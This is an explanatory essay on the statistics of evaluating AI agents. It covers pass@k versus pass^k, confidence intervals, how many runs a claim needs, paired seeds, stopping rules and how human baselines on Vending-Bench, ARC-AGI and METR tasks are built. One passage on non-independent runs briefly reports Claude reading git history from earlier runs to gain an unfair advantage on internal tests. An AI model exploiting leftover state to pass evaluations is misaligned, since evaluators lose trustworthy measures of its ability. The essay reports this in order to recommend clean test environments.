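With more than one task, an evaluator has to estimate pass@k and pass^k separately for each task and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first and applying the formulas afterwards gives a different answer. Compare an agent that always succeeds on one task and always fails on another with an agent that succeeds half of the time on both:

| Success probabilities on the two tasks | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
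|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Someone who saw only the average of 50% would calculate a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3% for both agents. But for the agent that always passes one task and always fails the other, pass@k and pass^k stay at 50% however large k becomes, because each task has the same result on every run. (All figures are derived.)

Most real sets of tasks lie between these extremes. Chen and colleagues give Codex's success probabilities for three of their programming problems, which are enough to see the effect:

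| Problem | p | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | 99.999% | 59% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 61% | 0.01% |
| Decode text in which groups of three letters have been rotated | 0.005 | 2.5% | about 0% |
| Average of the three problems | 0.36 | 54% | 20% |
| Wrongly calculated from the average p | 0.36 | 89% | 0.6% |

(All values of pass@5 and pass^5 are derived.) The shortcut makes the model look much better at succeeding at least once, and much worse at succeeding every time, than it is. The error always goes in these directions when tasks differ in difficulty. The agent succeeds repeatedly on easy tasks, which keeps pass^k up, and repeated attempts seldom help on hard tasks, which keeps pass@k down.

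The same pattern appears in the coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected. One of their agents had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If *p* were 0.344 for every task, pass@5 would be 87.9% and pass^5 only 0.5% (derived). By a rough estimate from the published figures, this agent would fail all five attempts on 47.1% of the tasks, succeed in all five on 15.5% and have mixed results on the remaining 37.4% (derived).

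This calculation concerns repetitions of the same task, but a business may care about success across different tasks. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* applies its 34.3% to an airline agent that handles three rebooking requests in a row, which would normally be three different tasks. If each request is drawn at random from everything customers ask for, the chance that all three succeed is the cube of the average success rate, whatever the mix of easy and hard requests. The shortcut that gives the wrong pass^k is therefore correct here. If half of all requests are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, five random requests all succeed 3% of the time, but a customer who repeats one random request five times has a 50% chance of five successes (derived).

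The measures respond to different parts of the task mix, so an agent can improve on one and not on another. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (extra training that makes successful behaviour more likely) on about 500 simulated business tasks. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of the five business areas, and the estimates of pass^k also improved. But the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20.

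The formulas help explain this result. When training raises *p* on a task from 0.5 to 0.7, pass^5 rises from 3% to 17%, but pass@20 was already above 99.99%, so it can hardly rise. When training raises *p* from 0 to 0.05 on a task the agent could not do before, pass@20 rises from 0% to 64%, while pass^5 stays close to zero (all derived). Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve, and did little to extend their range.

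### When runs are not independent

All of these formulas assume that each run of a task has the same *p* and that runs are independent, meaning one run's result doesn't make another's more or less likely. If an agent has failed four times, the formulas still use the same *p* for its fifth attempt.

Files or data left over from an earlier run can break this assumption. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (a record of changes to the code) from previous runs. A later run could then succeed because an earlier one had done part of the work. Runs can also fail together, for example when they all exceed the same memory limit. Anthropic advises evaluators to start every run in a clean environment.

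Retries in ordinary use often break the assumption, because a user who asks again will usually explain what went wrong, and the agent may still have its earlier attempt in memory. The chance of success on the second attempt could then be higher than *p*, or lower if the agent holds on to a mistaken idea, as several of the vending agents did. pass@k measures success over fresh starts, so it does not predict how well an agent corrects itself after a failure.

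Results can also mislead, less obviously, when several runs share the same conditions. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a *p* of 0.9 when its server is quiet and 0.5 when it is busy, and that the two states are equally common. Its average *p* is 0.7, so the formula gives a pass^5 of 17%. But if all five runs take place on the same afternoon, with the server either quiet or busy throughout, the chance of five successes is 31%, the average of 59% on a quiet afternoon and 3% on a busy one. The chance of at least one success falls slightly, from 99.8% to 98.4%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that shared conditions, such as the same prompt template or the same cached data, can raise pass^k above the value for independent runs with the same average success rate, but can't push it below that value.

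If an evaluator does every run on one afternoon, the results only show how the agent performs in that afternoon's conditions. Fifty more runs before the evening would produce a very precise estimate of either 0.9 or 0.5, with no sign that the other value exists. Similarly, results from a simulation that uses one fixed seed for every run may not carry over to a year with different customers and delays.

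Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Combining runs from both set-ups therefore mixes two values of *p*.

Some evaluators may also count the automatic tests in a coding task as if they were separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when someone enters the number of tests as n and the number passed as c. One attempt that passes four of ten tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, although both passed 40% of their tests and neither solved the task. Tests of a single program are not independent attempts, since one mistake can make many of them fail.

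In a simulated comparison of three agents, this error produced scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct method gave 0% to 12.5%. Jiang and colleagues write that current benchmarks make this error, but their figures come from artificial data, so the figures show how large the error can be, not how common it is. They also gave a real coding agent one attempt at each of five software issues. Its code passed an average of 80% of the tests for each issue but fully resolved only one issue.

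## How many runs an evaluation needs

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One success can show that an agent can reach the human baseline, but it takes 29 successes in a row to support the claim that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. The number needed for a claim about the average score depends on how much the scores vary. These numbers assume the baseline is known exactly. If it comes from only a few people, the comparison is less certain no matter how many times the agent runs.

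### Single successes and long streaks

One success is enough to show that an agent can succeed at least once, provided that someone has checked it. The check is needed because a grader can make a mistake or the agent can exploit a loophole in the simulation, and no other run supports the claim.

Repeated failures can't prove that an agent is unable to succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator can rule out any *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely, which leaves values up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After five failures in five runs, *p* could still be as high as 45%. The limit falls to 26% after ten straight failures and 3% after 100. For more than about 30 runs, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 (all derived).

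A claim about reliability needs a streak of successes. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an agent succeeds in at least a share r of its runs, and will accept this only if all n planned runs succeed. An agent whose true success probability is exactly r would pass by luck with probability r^n, so n has to be large enough to bring r^n down to 0.05. For an r of 90%, 28 runs give 5.2% and 29 runs give 4.7%, so the plan needs 29 runs. A plan that allows one failure needs more:

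| Claimed success rate | Runs needed if none may fail | Runs needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

All figures in the table are derived. Five successes in five runs support only the claim that an agent succeeds at least 55% of the time, at about 95% confidence, because an agent with a 55% success rate would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Five runs are also too few to reliably reveal occasional failures, since an agent that fails in 10% of its runs will succeed in all five 59% of the time (derived).

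Plans that allow no failures also reject many good agents. An agent with a *p* of 0.95 succeeds in more than 90% of its runs, but it would complete 29 runs without a failure only 23% of the time. With a *p* of 0.99, it would pass the 29-run plan 75% of the time and the 46-run plan, which allows one failure, 92% of the time (all derived). The 17 extra runs mostly keep a very reliable agent from being rejected because of a single chance failure.

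### Intervals for a success rate

Most evaluators report a success rate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain that rate is. Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate, *p*, in 95% of repeated experiments. For three successes in five runs, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is 15% to 95%. If *p* were 15%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if *p* were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

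| Result | Exact 95% interval (derived) |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| 30 of 50 | 45% to 74% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many runs. The exact 95% interval for five successes in five runs starts at 48% (derived). The 55% above is higher because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

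A simpler and common formula is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many results follow a bell curve, so it is inaccurate when there are few results. It gives 17% to 103% for three out of five, and exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, for five out of five. If an agent's *p* is 0.8, the interval from this formula contains 0.8 in only 67% of five-run experiments (all derived).

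Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 results, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the approximate Wilson score interval, which runs from 23% to 88% for three successes in five runs (derived). They consider the exact method too cautious because it guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually exceeds that, which makes its intervals wider. The wider intervals may still be worth accepting for someone who has to defend a claim about five runs.

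### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of *p* is before the runs. The results then shift the prior towards the values of *p* that make those results more likely. The simplest prior treats every *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data.

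For three successes in five runs, the estimate of *p* is 4/7, or 57%, with a 95% credible interval from 22% to 88%. Given the prior, *p* has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval the same way.

After five successes in five runs, the estimate of *p* is 6/7, or 86%. The probability that *p* exceeds 0.9 is 47%, and the chance that the next five runs all succeed is 6/11, or 55%. This 55% is a more sensible forecast than the unbiased estimate of pass^5, which is 100%. The probability that *p* exceeds 0.9 rises above 95% only after 28 straight successes, almost the same number as before (all derived).

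The prior can also contain real evidence. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one. Suppose the old version succeeded in eight of ten runs and the new one in three of five (invented figures). If the evaluator gives the old runs full weight, the estimate for the new version rises from 57% to 71% (derived). This reduces the number of new runs needed if the two versions perform similarly. If the update made the agent worse, the old successes will hide some of the decline, because five new runs are too few to outweigh them.

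### Intervals for an average score

For a numeric score such as profit, the 95% interval for the mean is the observed mean plus or minus t × SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t, which is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for twenty, accounts for the standard deviation being an estimate. The interval therefore extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean with five runs, 0.72 with ten and 0.47 with twenty (derived).

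The invented shop's five profits, from $180 to $1,900, have a mean of $610 and a standard deviation of about $727. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −$292 to $1,512 (derived). The $500 baseline is well inside this range, so the five runs don't establish that the agent's long-run average is above $500.

This interval assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and it can fail completely when results fall into two groups. The erratic agent has a long-run mean of $600, but in a third of five-run experiments it scores $250 every time. The standard deviation is then zero, so the interval shrinks to exactly $250 (derived), and the five scores provide no evidence that a $2,000 run is possible.

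### More runs or more tasks

An evaluator with several tasks has to decide how often to repeat each one. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider population, and each gets the same number of runs, the uncertainty of the average success rate follows this formula:

variance of the mean = (between-task variance + average within-task variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

The between-task variance measures how much *p*, the agent's probability of passing a task, differs from task to task. The within-task variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. The standard error of the mean is the square root of its variance. More runs per task reduce only the within-task part of that variance, while more tasks reduce both parts.

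Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the average within-task variance is 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance of the mean by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. Further runs can reduce it by at most two thirds in total, which would narrow the confidence interval by 42% (derived).

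Milletarì and Kundu simulated an evaluation of this kind, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48.25%, but its standard error depends on the question:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's success rate on these 20 tasks | 0.020 | 44% to 52% |
| Its success rate on all tasks of this kind | 0.073 | 34% to 63% |
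| Neither: all 400 runs wrongly counted as separate tasks | 0.025 | 43% to 53% |

A standard error of 0.025 would be right for 400 different tasks with one run each (derived). The 400 runs here cover only 20 tasks, and if those happen to be easy, the result will be a precise estimate of how well the agent does on easy tasks only.

The same mistake with real data can make intervals too narrow or too wide. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as needed for a claim about these 99.

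*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues) makes the pooling error in its formula for confidence intervals, which divides by the total number of runs. Its later formula for allocating a fixed number of runs keeps the between-task and within-task variances separate. By that formula, if 400 runs are available, 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This assumes that the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, a higher ratio than the paper reports for any agent. For the least consistent agent tested, the reduction would still be 61% (derived).

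How much repetition helps depends on how often an agent's results on a task are mixed. In the programming tests of Zhou and colleagues, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the most variable one. These were single answers at a low temperature, not long agent runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found more variation in their coding agents. For DeepSWE-preview in its own training software, the published spread implies that about half of the variance came from within tasks, so repetition could narrow the interval by up to about 29%. (This is a rough derived estimate, since the spread comes from only ten passes through the tasks.)

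Lowering the temperature can reduce within-task variance without extra runs, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the agent at that temperature. At temperature 0, a model is always right on a true-or-false question it used to get right 70% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 30% of the time. In Miller's example, this removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, which more runs per task can't reduce. A real agent's success rate can also change. DeepSWE-preview, in a minimal software frame, solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

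New tasks also cost money to build. Zhou and colleagues derive the most economical number of runs per task:

best number of runs = √((within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

Suppose a new simulated business costs $20,000 to build and each run costs $500. The formula then gives about nine runs per business with the variances in Miller's example, and about three with the typical ratio that Zhou and colleagues measured. Estimating this ratio itself requires some repeated runs. In the programming test, two or three runs of each of about 50 problems were enough for a usable estimate. Mustahsan and colleagues found that a related measure, the share of variance that lies between tasks, stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per task on the easier levels of GAIA, a test of research and tool use, and after about 32 on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions.

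### Fifty runs of one shop

Fifty runs of one vending simulation still count as one task in the formula, so extra runs don't reduce the between-task variance. With the variances in Miller's example, the standard error of an estimate for businesses in general would be 0.29 even after 1,000 runs (derived). The evaluator couldn't calculate this error from the data, because results from one shop don't show how much shops differ.

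Running variants of one simulation only partly solves the problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined school mathematics problems generated from templates, each of which produces many versions of the same question. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the test drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when it drew ten versions from each of ten templates. About three quarters of the variation in success came from the template, so a tenth version of the same question added little information.

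The harm from relying on few sources varies with the material. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from 12 software projects. Differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random. When Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole projects, they contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one.

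A vending machine moved to a different street, with new prices and customers, is probably closer to a new version of a template than to a new project. Testing this requires building several such machines and measuring how much the agent's results differ between them.

### Comparing two agents

Comparing two agents takes more runs than estimating one agent's performance, because both agents' results are uncertain. The problem predates language models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts that comparisons based on a few runs per task were so unreliable in deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that researchers began to recommend interval estimates.

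For coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the median variation they observed, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine passes per agent. A one-point difference takes 36 passes, which is 18,000 runs, or about 7.7 billion tokens per agent at the average length of their runs (derived). These counts account only for chance variation on those 500 tasks. A claim about coding in general would also have to allow for the choice of tasks.

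Their figures match the rule that each agent needs about 16 × (SD / difference)² runs, where SD is the standard deviation between runs (derived). Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. On Vending-Bench 2, where each leaderboard average comes from only five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5. If both models vary as much as Opus 5 does, reliably detecting a gap that size would take about 18 runs per model if Andon Labs' ± figure is a standard deviation, and about 91 if it is a standard error (derived).

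Shared random seeds can reduce these numbers. If two agents run the same shop with the same seed, both face the same rainy weeks and late deliveries, and the evaluator can compare them seed by seed. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two agents' standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same seed. If the standard deviations are equal, a paired comparison with r runs in total is worth r/(1 − ρ) unpaired runs. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the value of each run. With no correlation the pairing gains nothing, and with a negative one it does harm.

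Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, demonstrated the method on a simulated economy of 100 households whose government learns its own tax policy. He ran the economy with and without a universal basic income on each of 22 seeds, for 44 runs in total. In one version, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while an analysis that ignored the shared seeds gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Judging by the widths of the intervals, an unpaired analysis would need about 930 runs to match the precision of the 44 paired ones (derived).

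AI agents that use language models are unlikely to gain that much from pairing runs by seed. In Sharma's simulation, the seed fixed every source of randomness, including the government's training, and the correlation between paired runs for wealth inequality in this version was 0.96. In a vending simulation, a seed can fix the weather and the customers but not the model's words. With a correlation of 0.3, 44 paired runs would be only as informative as 63 unpaired runs (derived). The software also has to tie each random draw to a particular day and event. If it takes the next number from a list instead, one extra email from one agent could shift every later draw, and the two shops would no longer have the same weather.

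### When to stop

The calculations for fixed numbers of runs assume that the evaluator chose the number in advance. Suppose someone instead runs an agent until it first beats the baseline and reports one success divided by the number of runs. The reported rate averages −p ln(p)/(1 − p), which is 40% if *p* is 20%. In that case, one experiment in five ends after a single run with a reported rate of 100%, and another 16% end after two runs with a rate of 50%. Long unlucky sequences lower the average only a little, because a rate can't fall below zero (all derived).

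The bias disappears if the evaluator decides in advance to stop after a fixed number of successes, at least two, and leaves the last run out of the calculation. If the target is three successes and the third comes in run 11, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%. The last run is left out because the stopping rule guarantees that it is a success.

A Bayesian estimate doesn't remove the problem for a particular agent. With the uniform prior, if testing stops at the first success, the estimate for an agent whose *p* is 20% still averages 38% (derived). The estimates would be right on average across many agents if their success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

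Extending a failed test also makes an unreliable agent more likely to pass. Suppose an evaluator requires 29 runs with no failures, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 46 runs with one failure allowed. Either plan alone would pass an agent with a *p* of 0.9 at most 5% of the time. Together they pass it 7.2% of the time (derived), because the agent gets a second chance.

Hariri and colleagues propose adding runs until the credible interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This is safer than stopping when the result looks good, because the target width doesn't depend on whether the agent is ahead. The rule is still slightly more likely to end an evaluation after an early streak. After five runs, the 95% interval is 46 percentage points wide if all five succeeded, but 66 points wide if only three did (derived). With a target of 50 points, the evaluator would stop in the first case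 and continue in the second.

They also advise against declaring a winner while two agents' intervals overlap. This rule is stricter than it sounds, because when two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the probability that the higher-scoring agent is better is already about 99.7% by the formula in the same paper (derived). An evaluator who follows the rule will rarely name the wrong winner but will need more runs to name one.

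### Fitting the plan to the budget

Few people can afford 299 runs of a long simulation. One simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so the plans that allow no failures would cost about $23,500 for a 90% claim, $47,800 for a 95% claim and $242,000 for a 99% claim (derived).

Testing a 90% claim can take far fewer runs if the agent is bad. An agent fails the 29-run plan at its first failure, so the evaluator can stop there without changing the verdict. On average, an agent with a *p* of 0.5 would need only two runs, and one with a *p* of 0.9 would need between nine and ten (derived). Stopping early gives a verdict on the claim but not a fair estimate of *p*.

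An evaluation can also need fewer runs if it uses the scores themselves, because a pass-or-fail result discards the margin. If scores follow a bell curve, five runs are enough to support the claim that at least 90% of runs beat the baseline, provided the mean of those five is at least 3.4 standard deviations above it (derived). GPT-5.6 Terra's mean on Vending-Bench 2 was $7,343, with a standard deviation of about $830 on the less favourable reading of the leaderboard. By this method, at least 90% of its runs would end above roughly $4,500 (derived). The method's weakness is that the bell curve has to hold in the lower tail, which would include a shop that collapses in its second week, and five ordinary runs can't show whether such collapses happen.

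If the claim is about running businesses in general, a small number of runs gives a more precise estimate when spread across several simulations. With the variances in Miller's example, 30 runs of one shop give a standard error of 0.30 for the average success rate across all shops. Three runs in each of ten shops reduce it to 0.12, and one run in each of 30 shops reduces it to 0.09 (derived). But with only one run per shop, evaluators can't tell predictable failures from random ones.

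## The human baseline also varies

So far, the invented shop has had a fixed human baseline of $500. Suppose that figure is the median for ten people who each ran the shop once and made $150, $260, $330, $430, $480, $520, $600, $730, $900 and $1,300. The two who made $730 and $900 had managed real shops. "Human level" could also mean several things other than the median. The agent's five runs averaged $610.

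| "Human level" means | Mark | Is the agent's $610 above it? |
|---|---|---|
| One person, chosen at random | $150 to $1,300 | In seven cases out of ten |
| The median person | $500 | Yes |
| The average person | $570 | Yes |
| The average experienced person | $815 | No |
| The best of the ten | $1,300 | No |
| A good strategy, worked out on paper | $3,000, say | No |

All of these figures are invented or derived. Real evaluations use every kind of mark in the table, often under the same name.

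### One person and one calculation

The human score of $844.05 in Vending-Bench comes from one person who played once. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that a single result gives no variance to compare with the models', but they expected people to vary much less than the models. They based this partly on asking the player, who thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they played.

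That is plausible, since most agents failed over late deliveries that a person would probably have waited for. But it is a guess about runs that never took place, and avoiding bankruptcy is much easier than earning $844 every time. Another player might have earned $600 or $1,500. Backlund and Petersson accept that human results would vary somewhat, because Sonnet's best runs show that some successful strategies earn far more than others. The human player negotiated prices and tried many different products but, unlike Sonnet, never identified that sales rose on certain days of the week.

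A person who plays the simulation again remembers which products sold, while an agent can start every run with no memory of the last one. A person's second score therefore partly reflects practice. For this reason, evaluators usually build the human distribution from many people who each play once and the agent's from many runs of one agent. Only the human spread then includes differences in skill between people.

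Andon Labs estimated the human baseline for Vending-Bench 2 without having anyone play. Its figure of roughly $63,000 assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, which comes to about $62,200 and leaves 63 days of the year without profit (both derived), presumably to get the business going. The estimate indicates how much room the agents have to improve. It doesn't show that people would do better than GPT-6 Astra's $15,515, because a real person playing for the first time might also fall far short of $63,000.

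### "Humans can solve every task"

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, reported two human scores when it launched the set. The "human panel" scored 100% because every task had been solved by at least two people, while the average test-taker scored 60%. An agent that solved 70% of the tasks would score 10 points above the average test-taker and 30 points below the panel.

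The 100% human score in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) means that at least one person in the panel solved each task, much as an agent's peak score counts a task as solved if at least one run succeeds. The study tested 407 people, who attempted 33 test grids each on average (derived), and it gives no evidence that any one person could score 100%.

The designers also guaranteed the 100% by how they chose the tasks. A candidate task advanced only if at least two people solved it, or at least one of its test grids, within two guesses. This rule removes impossible tasks but keeps many that most people would fail. ARC Prize reports that about nine or ten people attempted each task on average. With nine people, a task that each has a 60% chance of solving would pass 99.6% of the time, and a task that only one person in five can solve would still pass 56% of the time (both derived).

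Even the average human score depends on what the evaluator counts. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including many that did not make the final set. For the final set, they report 66% when every attempt counts equally and 75% when they average by task.

The same gap between a panel's combined score and an individual's appears in the other ARC sets. For the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them. The average in ARC Prize's table is 64.2%, but for a public set of tasks. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people recruited online, found that 98.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks were solved by at least one person, with about ten people per task and three attempts each, or around 30 tries per task (derived). The study notes that the figure would probably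 rise with 1,000 people per task, just as an agent's peak performance rises with more runs.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 people, who had one attempt at each game they saw. At least two people beat each game, so ARC Prize calls the set 100% solvable by humans. ARC Prize also published play and win counts for the 25 public games, in which people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42% (derived). All ten people who played the easiest game won, but only two of 14 won the hardest.

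ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions a player takes on each level compared with a human baseline. That baseline was originally the second-best player's action count. Among ten players whose results follow a bell curve, the second-best is on average one standard deviation better than the mean (derived), and some of that advantage is luck. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make the lowest action count impossible to reach. ARC Prize has since changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on the score for each level. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but an agent that scores 100% now matches a typical player instead of a very good one.

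### How long a task takes a person

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long skilled people take to complete its tasks and uses those times to grade their difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Outside professionals with about five years of experience on average did the longer tasks.

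For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two others give up after 8. The human time is then 3 hours, although half of the people who tried the task failed. Of 558 actual attempts at METR's longer tasks, 286 (51%) succeeded.

Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures because some people lacked the right expertise or seemed to get bored, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for a model. The payment scheme also rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task they were more likely to finish. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the models look worse. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that most attempts had to end at about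 eight hours, which would also remove the slowest successes.

The choice of people can matter even more than the choice of average. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. On one bug, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. Both were skilled, but the maintainer already knew the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, not someone who knows the project.

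METR's enlarged collection (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times. The other 26 (derived) rely on estimates. In their notes, the task contributor expresses some doubt about the measured times and much more about the estimates.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents' success rates with people's actual success rates at each task length, rather than with a fixed rate such as 50%. This more directly measures whether an agent matches people, but the result depends heavily on how hard METR's contractors tried. Using this method, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* finds that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the contractors. If better-paid people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model matches them only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes.

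### Comparing runs with people

An evaluator with several human results can compare all the agent runs with all the human runs. One simple measure is the probability that a randomly chosen agent run beats a randomly chosen human run. To estimate it, the evaluator pairs every agent run with every human run and calculates the share of pairs the agent wins, counting a tie as half a win.

In the invented shop, pairing each of the five agent runs with each of the ten people gives 50 pairs. The agent's $1,900 run beats all ten people, its $420 run beats three, its $310 run beats two, and its $240 and $180 runs beat one each. The agent therefore wins 17 of the 50 pairs, or 34%. Its average profit is higher than the human average, but a randomly chosen run would lose to a randomly chosen person about two times in three.

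A rank test, usually the Mann-Whitney test, estimates how unlikely this count would be if the agent and the people had the same distribution of scores. Every ordering of the 15 scores would then be equally likely, and the agent would win 25 pairs on average. It would win 17 or fewer, or 33 or more, in 37% of experiments (derived), so these results are compatible with no difference between the agent and the people.

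With very few people, even a perfect record for the agent can be weak evidence. Suppose all five of an agent's runs beat every person tested. If there is one person, that person is equally likely to occupy any of the six places in the ranking, so they come last by chance one time in six. With more people, the probability is one divided by the number of ways to place them among all the scores:

| People tested | Ways to place them | Chance that all five runs beat everyone |
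|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1/6, or 17% |
| 2 | 21 | 1/21, or 4.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 1/56, or 1.8% |

The figures in the table are one-sided p-values from the rank test, all derived. The usual threshold is 5%, which a comparison of five runs with one person can never reach. In Vending-Bench, at most three of Sonnet's five runs beat the human, and if Sonnet and people had the same distribution, three or more would do so half of the time (derived). The rank test ignores the size of the wins, so its result does not reflect Sonnet's average of about $3,375 in its three profitable runs. But with only one human score, nobody can tell how unusual $3,375 would be for a person.

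More agent runs only partly make up for testing few people. If an agent beats one person in all 19 runs, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. This is evidence that the two distributions differ, but not that the agent beats most people, because the one person tested might have been unusually bad. Even if an agent earned the same amount in every run, beating one randomly chosen person would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 95% of people being better than the agent. Beating three people lowers this limit to 63%, and beating ten lowers it to 26% (all derived). The formula is the one used earlier to find the highest plausible success rate after a series of failures, with people in place of runs.

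An evaluator who wants to show that an agent is about as good as people needs a non-inferiority test. A high p-value in a rank test isn't enough, since a small experiment can miss a large difference. In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator sets a margin before seeing the results, then checks whether the data rule out the agent being worse than people by more than that margin. They do if the lower confidence limit for the difference in means (agent minus human) is above the negative of the margin.

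Suppose 20 agent runs have a mean of $560 and a standard deviation of $100, while 20 people have a mean of $580 and a standard deviation of $150. The difference is −$20, and its standard error is √(100²/20 + 150²/20), or about $40. The one-sided 95% lower limit is about −$88. The agent passes with a margin of $100 but fails with a margin of $50. With the same means and standard deviations from only five runs and five people, the limit falls to about −$173, and the agent fails both. Unlimited agent runs against five people would still leave a standard error of $67, all of it from the human side. (The scores are invented and the results derived.)

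### Unequal conditions

A statistical test can show that two sets of scores differ, but the difference may come from the conditions rather than the players' ability. In Vending-Bench, the human stopped after five hours and 67 simulated days, when the machine was still making sales. The models could continue for 2,000 messages, and an average o3-mini run lasted about 107 days. The human gained about $5.10 per simulated day and o3-mini about $3.80. At the same daily rate, the human would have had about $1,050 after 107 days, more than o3-mini's mean of $907. These figures are rough because they are calculated by dividing one average by another. o3-mini's 7% lead over the human may therefore come entirely from longer runs.

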